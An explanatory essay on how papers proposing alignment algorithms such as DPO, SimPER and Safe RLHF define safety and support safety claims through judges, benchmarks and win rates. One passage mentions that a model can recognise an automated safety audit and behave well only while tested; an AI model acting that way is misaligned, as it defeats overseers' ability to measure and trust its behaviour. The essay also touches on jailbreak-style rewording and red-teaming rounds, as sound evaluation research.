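# How papers on new alignment algorithms define safety and support their safety claims

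## Safety claims in alignment papers and the evidence behind them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave the way people want. One active branch designs training algorithms for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical paper presents a new algorithm, compares a few models trained with it to models trained with older algorithms, and reports that the new models are safer, more harmless or better aligned.

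Papers that call a new model "safer" can base the claim on quite different measurements. In one paper, "safer" means that a second language model, acting as judge, tended to pick the new model's responses over the old one's. In others, it means that the model refused more requests for help with a crime, or that it kept refusing them after they were reworded to get around its training. A model can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another, so judging a safety claim requires knowing which measurement it rests on.

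### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline dangerous ones. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it aims to turn the model into an assistant. A method paper is one whose main contribution is a new algorithm or objective for post-training.

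The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, break it into three steps. Developers first collect good example answers and train the model to imitate them. Then they gather human comparisons between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. Finally, they train the first model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

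Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote by hand as a test. The prompt is a question about how the US presidential election works. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it claims to have looked the matter up and gives a fluent but wrong explanation of the Electoral College, with 270 electors in all (there are 538) and 250 votes needed to win (it takes 270). The first response is labeled as better because it is honest, but the team's reward models scored the second much higher.

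A reward model gives each response a number, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the labels. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no zero point separating harmful from harmless responses. From such labels, a reward model can learn that one recipe for poisoning a neighbour is worse than another without any label marking both as unacceptable.

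The last step then maximizes the average of r − β × (distance from the starting model), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is included because reward models have flaws, as the election pair shows, and training that maximizes only the score will exploit them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its many variants skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. The largest companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers, though it describes the aim of post-training as behaviour that fits a written constitution.

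### Helpful, honest and harmless

Most of this literature takes its idea of alignment from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021), which defines an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful AI makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for missing details. An honest AI is accurate and calibrated, so that when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A harmless AI avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts, watches for disguised requests for such help, and takes care when giving sensitive or consequential advice.

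Askell and colleagues warn that the three criteria in their definition are ambiguous, and they expect them to conflict. They also note that what people consider harmful varies with culture, user, time and place. They write that whoever deploys a system has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

Researchers still use the terms helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) ranks them among the most prominent and influential frameworks for assistants, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes post-training as the stage that gives outputs these qualities. Warnings about the terms have had less effect on practice. When Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons for Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset, they largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic's researchers later labelled a sample of the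 pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, when chance agreement would have been 50%.

Authors who reuse a dataset often inherit its definition of harm. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews 281 alignment papers from computational linguistics venues between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 75 treat alignment as optimizing for preferences, with ratings as a proxy for the underlying values. Another 32 treat it as a matter of safety constraints, and these often take their safety standards from existing datasets without checks on whether the standards are valid or suit a new population.

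### From an idea of harm to a sentence in an abstract

To get from an idea of harm to a published safety claim, a paper uses a set of prompts, a model's responses to them, a judge that grades the responses, and a statistic. Each of these can go wrong, and the easiest way to see how is to follow one result through them.

In a hypothetical example, a team invents an algorithm called QuietPO and sends 500 harmful requests to each of two versions of a model, one trained with DPO and the other with QuietPO. An LLM judge, a language model that grades responses in place of people, flags 60 of the DPO model's responses as harmful and 40 of the QuietPO model's. The paper's abstract states that QuietPO makes language models substantially safer.

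The problem can start with the definition of harm. Suppose the team defined harm as practical help with a crime. This is sensible to study, but it leaves out a wrong drug dose given in a friendly tone, or warm agreement with a user's delusion. QuietPO could make both more common without changing the count of 40. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes this gap as systematic, because benchmarks are described as covering broad harms such as manipulation or discrimination but test something narrow. Scores may even reflect a model's general capability more than its safety. Whether a score measures what people say it measures is called construct validity.

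The choice of test prompts can also change a paper's safety results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses before and after fine-tuning on school maths problems. After fine-tuning, the rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, but above it on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails. Both results used the same judge. A paper that used only one of these sets would have reached a firm conclusion that depended on which set it used.

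The responses are also a sample, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. QuietPO's evaluation used one response per request. If a model responds harmfully to some request 5% of the time, a single response will usually be harmless, but a user who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting a harmful one. A model can also score differently on its own than in a product, with no change in training, because the product may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation). Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions.

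Safety results also depend on the judge that scores the responses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes responded to safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used harm classifier from Meta, flagged many of these meaningless responses as unsafe, so a loss of ability registered as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with a judge that checks only whether the model complied or refused. Models complied more often than they gave harmful responses, because a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing. As the smallest model trained, its harmful responses often became rarer while its compliance rose. If the QuietPO paper had used the refusal judge, its figure of 40 might have been different, or the ranking might have flipped.

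The statistic behind a safety claim is often less reliable than it looks. An abstract can report a fall from 12% to 8% as a cut of a third or of four percentage points. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the data are consistent with both a large improvement and almost none. Few papers report this interval. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

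Many papers instead report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's response to a baseline's. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an 82.1% win rate on harmlessness for its method, alongside an average cost score. A win rate alone doesn't show how many responses were harmful. If both models refuse all 500 requests and QuietPO's refusals are more courteous, QuietPO could win 82% of the comparisons even though neither model gave a harmful response. An average can also hide a loss on one test behind a gain on another. HELM Safety, a public benchmark, averages five tests into one score, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) observes that people commonly read that score as a measurement of model safety.

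QuietPO could have named its judge and reported that, on 500 English requests for help with crimes, the judge flagged 8% of the new model's responses and 12% of the old model's. The experiment fully supports that statement. "Substantially safer" omits the request set, the judge and the sampling, and leaves readers to decide what "safer" means.

### Five kinds of claim

Readers might interpret a safety claim in at least five ways, which require different evidence. The table lists them from the weakest claim to the strongest.

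| Kind of claim | What it asserts | What it would mean for QuietPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-fit | The method satisfies a given set of preferences better than another method does | A judge picks its responses over DPO's more often than not |
| Test-set harm | The model gives fewer harmful responses on a named set of prompts | 8% against 12% on these 500 requests |
| Ordinary-use | The model will cause less harm among ordinary users | People who chat with it day to day will come to less harm |
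| Attack-resistance | The model stays safe when someone tries to make it misbehave | A determined person who rewords the requests still gets no help |
| Disposition | The model has safer values or aims, including where nobody is testing it | It would avoid harm even if it could tell that no one was watching |

Each step down the table generally covers more situations that the experimenter has not seen, but a claim lower in the table does not always imply the ones above it. For example, a model could withstand every known attack and still give bad medical advice to users who mean no harm.

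Claims of the first kind, about preference fit, are easily mistaken for claims of the second. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, proposes a preference algorithm whose responses, according to the abstract, are on average "more honest, helpful, truthful and safe" than those of existing methods. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the outputs of six models side by side, on general instructions and on news summaries, and counted how often each model came first. The stronger of their two variants won clearly on honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, but neither variant led on safety. On the instructions, the rival algorithm KTO led with 16.76%, against 16.37% and 16.12% for the new variants. On the summaries, another rival, ORPO, led with 16.31%, against 15.23% and 14.50%. The abstract's claim is true if "on average" means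 better than the mean of the four older methods, since both variants beat that mean, but it is still a claim about preference fit. News summaries offer few openings for harm, and the researchers say they did no red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the general point that maximizing user preference alone does not reliably prevent harmful output.

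Sometimes an abstract moves from one kind of safety claim to another within a few lines. *DNAlign* (2026) first reports that its method "consistently reduces harmful outputs" across several models, which is a claim about harm on a test set. Two sentences later, it describes the results as indicating a "practically deployable solution for safe LLM alignment". A deployed model answers ordinary users' own questions, and fewer harmful outputs on a test set are at best indirect evidence of how safely it will do so. Bai and colleagues were more careful. Crowdworkers preferred their model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but they add in a footnote that this figure may not represent performance on real-world tasks and that the evaluation "was not adversarial", so they don't present it as evidence about ordinary use or resistance to attack.

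A claim that a model resists attacks needs evidence from actual attacks. The usual statistic is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, altered to get past safety training, that a judge says the model fulfilled. Wording can also make it unclear whether a paper is claiming this kind of resistance. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) promises better "safety robustness" in its full title, which could equally mean resistance to hostile prompts or safety that survives further training.

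Claims about a model's disposition are the hardest to support with scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that tuned a model against an automated audit of ten safety dimensions, including deception and self-harm. The paper also notes that if a model recognizes the audit, it can behave well during the audit and not afterward, in which case the score measures how well the model recognizes tests.

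A model can be safer than others by one measure and less safe by another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but was the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, it did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and slightly worse than another Claude model, Opus 5.

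Method papers nonetheless tend to summarize their safety claims in a short phrase. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that their algorithm "can enhance the safety capability" of models. *PolicyAlign* (2026) refers to "consistently improving safety while preserving helpfulness", and *Suan* (2026) to "harmless, helpful, and compliant" behaviour. Each of these phrases could describe any row of the table except perhaps the first.

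"Aligned" is even less precise. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in language processing the word used to mean matching elements such as the words of a Chinese sentence and an English one, and now covers bringing a model's outputs into line with human expectations. All five kinds of claim fit the newer meaning. Dönmez and Falenska had annotators use titles and abstracts to label the target behaviour in each of the 281 papers they studied, and the most common label was "underspecified".

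## The case for judging an algorithm by preference win rates

Many method papers need only a preference-fit claim, the weakest of the five kinds, and there is a good argument that they should make no stronger one. An algorithm such as DPO trains a model to fit a set of preferences. What those preferences contain depends on whoever collected them, and how the finished product affects its users depends on many later choices. The algorithm's inventor controls neither, but can show that, given the same model and preferences, the new algorithm satisfies the preferences better than the old one. A win rate measures this fairly directly.

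### What goes into the DPO loss

The DPO loss contains very little apart from the preferences themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the last step of RLHF, which maximizes reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. That problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two models:

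r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y a response. π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model produces y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, usually called the reference model. Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. Fitting what remains to the labels gives the loss:

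L = −average of log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The average runs over all preference pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other. Each log ratio is positive if training has made that response more likely and negative if less likely. σ stands for the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between the two log ratios into a probability that the label is right. The loss is small when that probability is high.

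Before training, both ratios equal one, σ gives 50%, and the loss is about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the paper's default, σ reaches 95% only when the preferred response's ratio is about six trillion times the other's. Two responses of a hundred tokens (word pieces) each can reach that with an average relative shift of only about 34% per token. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important because models trained with a cruder objective could produce meaningless text. One such model answered a summarization prompt by repeating the word "when".

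Nothing in the formula refers to harm. The loss is computed the same way whether the preferred response declines to explain a poison or is a tidier summary. A defender of win rates would see this as a strength, because the labels can reflect any dislike of harm that the annotators have.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) extend this idea in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They note that annotators feel strongly about a pair when one response is harmful or toxic, but DPO records only which response won. Their method subtracts an offset inside σ that grows with the difference in quality, so the model has to separate a toxic response from a clean one by a wider margin than it would two acceptable ones. They tested it by training a model to avoid toxic text and finding the best trade-offs between a high reward and a small distance from the starting model. The new method produced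 all of those trade-offs with 8,000 and 9,000 preference pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000. The case for preference measures is strongest in experiments like this one, where the preference is itself about toxicity, so a better fit to it is evidence of less toxicity, at least as the reward function defines it.

### Comparing algorithms on equal terms

The cleanest experiment in the DPO paper used an existing sentiment classifier, rather than people, as the source of the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Across 22 training runs, they compared DPO with other methods, including PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the starting model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier's scores. Since the starting model and the reward were the same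 throughout, the algorithm is the natural explanation for the difference.

A similar logic applies to real preferences. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose adjusting β during training according to how far apart the paired responses in each batch are, and leaving out pairs that look like outliers. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, once with DPO and once with their own method. Compared with DPO, their method raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for the smallest model, from 42.8% to 48.7% for the middle one, and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the largest. If they had also changed the data, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the algorithm.

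Even with fixed data, a comparison isolates the algorithm only if the researchers have tuned the older method about as carefully as their own. In a preliminary experiment with the middle-sized model, Wu and colleagues raised DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.5 on the ordinary HH pairs, and the win rate fell from 42% to 33%. That nine-point drop is larger than any gain from the new algorithm.

### What the DPO paper tested

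Rafailov and colleagues used win rates for conversation because it has no classifier that can serve as the true reward. For each test prompt, a judge sees the trained model's response and a baseline response in random order and picks the better one. A score of 50% means the model did as well as the baseline, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

For dialogue, they used the HH data, about 170,000 conversations that each end in a pair of responses, one marked as preferred. They first trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate the preferred responses, and then applied DPO. They tested the model on the single-exchange conversations in the test split, using the preferred responses as the baseline. GPT-4 was the judge. They gave it a prompt that began "For the following query to a chatbot, which response is more helpful?" and instructed it to write a one-sentence comparison and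 then the letter of its choice.

DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the dataset's preferred responses. It also did about as well as, or better than, a compute-intensive method that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The researchers used that method as a stand-in for RLHF because they found no prompt or sampling setting at which a public model, trained by others with PPO on the HH data, beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. The dialogue result is therefore a weaker comparison of DPO with RLHF than the film-review experiment, where both algorithms had the same starting point.

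The paper includes a few of GPT-4's verdicts, one of which involves safety. A user asks for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The DPO model refuses and calls the request unlawful and irresponsible. The dataset's preferred response gives some background on the family, including a ranch in Colorado, but no address. GPT-4 chose the refusal and credited it with emphasizing privacy and the law, although it was asked only which response was more helpful. A judge's idea of helpfulness can therefore include some caution, but the final win rate counts this win the same as one for a better essay plan and doesn't separate the two. The judge can also be wrong. When asked for seven plus two, the DPO model said nine and rambled on, while the dataset's preferred response was "11". GPT-4 chose "11" as the accurate answer.

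Rafailov and colleagues make a modest claim about how well DPO fits human preferences, and they support it with evidence of that fit. Their abstract says that DPO "matches or improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue", and they describe GPT-4 as a proxy for human judgments of summary quality and "response helpfulness". Their introduction mentions safety as one reason to want control over a model's behaviour, but they never say that DPO makes a model safer.

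### GPT-4 as a stand-in for people

Win rates of this kind are affordable because a language model does the judging. The model may judge differently from people, so Rafailov and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts, one that asked which summary better covered the important points and another that also asked for concision.

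Each comparison set one method's summaries against those of PPO at its best sampling setting. The table gives the results in per cent.

| | DPO | Imitation training only | PPO at a poor setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, human judges | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement, GPT-4 (simple) with people | 70 | 77 | 86 |
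| Agreement, GPT-4 (concise) with people | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement, people with each other | 65 | no data | 87 |

The agreement figures support the usual claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Agreement is high when one summary is clearly worse and much lower when the two methods perform similarly. For DPO against PPO, two people agreed only 65% of the time, when coin flips would give 50%, so it is not reasonable to expect a language model to agree with people much more often.

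The win rates are less reassuring. GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one, but with the simple prompt it gave DPO a 47% win rate against PPO, while people gave it 58%. GPT-4 and a person differed on 30% of judgments, and in roughly two thirds of those GPT-4 must have preferred PPO where the person preferred DPO. With about 270 judgments, each win rate has a margin of error of around six points, so the simple prompt may not have reversed the ranking. Still, a judge can agree with people on most pairs and get the comparison between two algorithms wrong, for instance if it favors longer text. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summarization results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, and they list the effect of the judge's prompt as a question for future work.

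In this check, volunteers compared only summaries. Nobody tested whether GPT-4 and people agree on which of two chatbot responses is more helpful, let alone which is less harmful. Extending the result to dialogue is a reasonable working assumption.

### How a helpfulness test became a safety test

Other researchers reused the set-up almost immediately. This is normal and mostly useful, since a shared test makes methods easier to compare. Wu and colleagues copied the judge's dialogue prompt word for word, including the question about helpfulness. They present their win rates as evidence of better performance, and say the field still needs metrics "beyond win rates".

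Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) changed the set-up in ways that affect what the win rate means. Their method, described in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, aligns a small model and then uses the change in its behaviour to train a larger one. They describe the HH task as either responding politely or refusing, which makes refusal part of the task in a way that the DPO paper's description does not. To save money, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and they took a higher win rate than DPO's as a sign of better "alignment capability".

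Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, train models for longer conversations and report an 82.8% win rate on HH data for their algorithm, REFUEL. This figure can't be compared with β-DPO's 57.1%, because the baseline for REFUEL was the starting model's own responses, while Wu and colleagues used the dataset's preferred ones. GPT-4 also judged whole conversations of up to five turns for REFUEL. REFUEL's lead of 2.6 points over its closest rival in the paper is small for a sample of 500 conversations. If the judgments were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be nearly five points.

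*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) repeats the DPO paper's dialogue test, and the largest change is that it presents the test as one of "safety alignment". The paper proposes a loss with no β and no reference model, which raises the average per-token probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it mainly on general benchmarks, then added a section on safety, noting that these benchmarks "focus mainly on helpfulness". For the safety test, they used the same size of Pythia model as the DPO paper, the same HH data and the same version of GPT-4 as judge, and again compared the model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. SimPER won about 60% of these comparisons, ahead of DPO and two other methods. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it can ensure responses that are "not only high-quality but also safe and harmless".

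Xiao and colleagues changed the judge's prompt to ask which response is "more helpful and harmless", so harm is at least part of the question. But GPT-4 must give a single verdict on both qualities, with no rule for cases where they conflict, and the line where it enters its choice still reads "More helpful". Xiao and colleagues also state that GPT-4's verdicts have proved consistent with human judgments, citing the DPO paper among other earlier work. The human check in that paper used summaries and a question about important points, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 judges harmlessness.

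| Algorithm | Model trained | Response to beat | Judge | Win rate on HH data | What the researchers say it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (2023) | Pythia-2.8B | Dataset's preferred response | GPT-4 | Above 50% | Helpfulness of responses |
| β-DPO (2024) | Pythia, three sizes | Dataset's preferred response | GPT-4 | Up to 57.1% | Performance |
| WSPO (2024) | Qwen2-7B | Dataset's preferred response | GPT-4o-mini | Above DPO's | Alignment capability |
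| REFUEL (2024) | Llama-3-8B | Starting model's response | GPT-4 | 82.8% | Quality of responses |
| SimPER (2025) | Pythia-2.8B | Dataset's preferred response | GPT-4 | About 60% | Safety alignment |

A 60% win rate is compatible with very different effects on safety. If one test prompt in ten gives the model a real chance to do harm, and the model wins on 42% of those prompts and 62% of the others, its overall win rate is 60%, even though it may have become worse on the prompts that matter for safety. SimPER may well have made Pythia less harmful, since the HH data include many comparisons that people made with harm in mind, but the win rate alone doesn't show that it did.

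### The move to general benchmarks

Since about 2024, many method papers have relied less on HH data and more on three general benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates on open-ended instructions, and MT-Bench uses a judge to score responses from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' bias toward long responses. The training data have also changed, most often to UltraFeedback, a large public collection of preference pairs.

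Preference win rates are mostly an improvement for comparing algorithms. The models are larger, the instructions more varied, and the gains often bigger. Zhu and colleagues raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 30.7% to 47.0%, and its Arena-Hard win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 48.5% for SimPER, 44.7% for SimPO (an earlier method without a reference model) and 40.3% for DPO. MT-Bench separates methods less well. All three algorithms score 7.7 on it with the base version of the same Llama model.

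Results from different papers are still hard to combine. Wu et al. and Xiao et al. both ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with settings taken from the SimPO paper, and got length-controlled win rates of 40.4% and 40.3%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, they got 21.0% and 26.8%. This 5.8-point difference between two runs of DPO is more than twice the 2.6 points that β-DPO gained over DPO on the same model.

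None of these benchmarks tests safety, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the tests focus on helpfulness. A paper that reports only these three scores provides evidence of preference fit but almost none about harm. Papers still use win rates to support safety claims. The 82.1% figure for harmlessness mentioned earlier, for example, comes from a 2026 paper.

### Is safety testing the deployer's job?

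A defender of win rates can accept all of this and still argue that method papers shouldn't be testing safety. Method papers rarely make this argument outright, but many are written as if it were true. Zhu and colleagues come close to making it when they say in their ethics statement that they did not consider safety or honesty in designing their loss.

There are good reasons to judge an algorithm by preference win rates. Nobody is going to deploy the Pythia-2.8B model from the DPO paper to the public. Companies that adopt DPO will run it on their own models with their own preference data, then add system prompts and filters. They would learn little about their product from a harm rate measured on the research model, and they have to test the product anyway. Askell and colleagues' view that deployers are responsible for how alignment is defined also supports this approach. Similarly, researchers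 don't expect a paper on a new gradient-descent optimizer to report a toxicity score, even though every chatbot is trained with such an optimizer.

This argument applies only to papers that claim nothing more than a better fit to preferences. Researchers who write that their algorithm makes responses "safe and harmless" are making a claim about harm, and they can't leave the evidence for it to a company that may never run the comparison.

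It also assumes that the algorithm is neutral, so that safety depends on the data and on later choices. The DPO loss gives a reason to doubt this. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so training can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Xiao and colleagues report that DPO and SimPO tend to do this. The lost probability goes to other responses, which no annotator compared. If the preferred response to a dangerous request was a refusal, the loss can fall while that refusal becomes less likely. The model may then refuse in other words or comply, depending on the details of training, and the preference labels don't determine which.

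Xiao and colleagues found that such side effects can be large. They trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on the same preference data with SimPO and with SimPER. The two models had the same MT-Bench score, and their length-controlled win rates were similar, at 22.0% for SimPO and 25.2% for SimPER. But on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the SimPO model scored 31.5% and the SimPER model 51.0%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the lower score comes from the falling probability of preferred responses, which in mathematics are often the correct answers.

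This experiment shows that two algorithms trained on the same data can score similarly on preference measures but very differently on mathematics, which those measures barely reflect. Because it tested mathematics rather than safety, it doesn't show that either algorithm makes a model more harmful. A company that has already chosen its algorithm will see only that algorithm's results, so it won't see such a difference. The researchers who wrote the method paper have both models and could test each for harm with little more effort than it takes to measure the win rate.

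## The case for measuring harm separately from helpfulness

Researchers who design algorithms specifically for safety do test their models for harm, because they think helpfulness and harm can move in opposite directions. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, for example, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to a Llama 3 model, once with safety preferences and once with helpfulness preferences.

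| Model | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate against the starting model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4 |
| DPO on safety preferences | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1 |
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 30.0% | 68.3% | 49.2 |

The model trained on helpfulness preferences has the highest win rate of the three, but it also gives harmful responses to 70% of the prompts, up from 53% before training. Even so, the average of the two scores rose slightly. Because of results like this, some researchers want to label helpfulness and harm separately, train a separate model on each set of labels, and score the two separately at the end.

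### Two comparisons and a safety label

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University turned this view into an algorithm that many later papers build on. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

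Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a complete, well-organized answer. The second is more helpful, but the first is less harmful. An annotator who can give only one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and annotators will do this differently. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, modestly more than the 61.7% for a single overall preference. Researchers who checked a sample of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate ones and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. This is weaker evidence, because the project's rules required rejecting any batch of labels that scored below 90%.

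A reward model is trained on the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way, but its scores are a poor guide to safety. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset with the same kind of labels, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether annotators had marked a response as safe.

The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels train a second model, the cost model, which gives each response a number C. Its loss has two parts:

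L = −average of log σ( C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l) ) − average of [ log σ( s_w C(x, y_w) ) + log σ( s_l C(x, y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the more harmful response in the pair, and s is +1 for a response that annotators marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more harmful responses higher costs. The second part pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, and an ordinary reward model has no such boundary. A cost of −3 corresponds to a predicted probability of harm of about 5%.

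### Maximizing reward under a limit on cost

Ideally, every response the model could produce would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ

R is the score from the reward model, E is the average over training prompts and the model's own responses, and τ is the limit. Dai and colleagues set τ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. They also kept RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model.

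The standard way to solve such a problem, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out compactly, is to fold the limit into the quantity being maximized:

E[R(x, y)] − λ ( E[C(x, y)] − τ )

The multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness in training. While the average cost is above the limit, training keeps raising λ, so reducing harm comes to count for more than adding help. Once the average falls below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again. In the loss that Dai and colleagues used, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). They count equally at λ = 1, and cost counts three times as much as reward at λ = 3. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset paper, trains its models with the same loss.

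A simpler method would fix the weight on harm in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still improved the model less than the adjustable multiplier did, according to GPT-4's comparisons.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some very harmful responses. If nine responses have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of +20, the average is −0.7, which is below a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "safety compensation". Several successors to Safe RLHF replace the average with a stricter requirement. One of them, HC-RLHF, uses a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, according to the review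 of earlier work in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

### What Safe RLHF found

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model that follows instructions but has had no safety training, through three rounds of Safe RLHF, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attack prompts to the training set.

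One of these attacks shows why a harm label is more useful than a check for refusals. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 began and ended by saying it couldn't answer, but in between it discussed which weapons would be easy to conceal and cause the most damage. A judge that looks only for a refusal could easily mark this response as safe.

Dai and colleagues built the final test set from prompts they wrote for each of the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. These figures show how much harm was left, which a win rate doesn't. The paper doesn't state how many prompts the set contains, so the margin of error is unknown, but a drop this large can't plausibly be noise.

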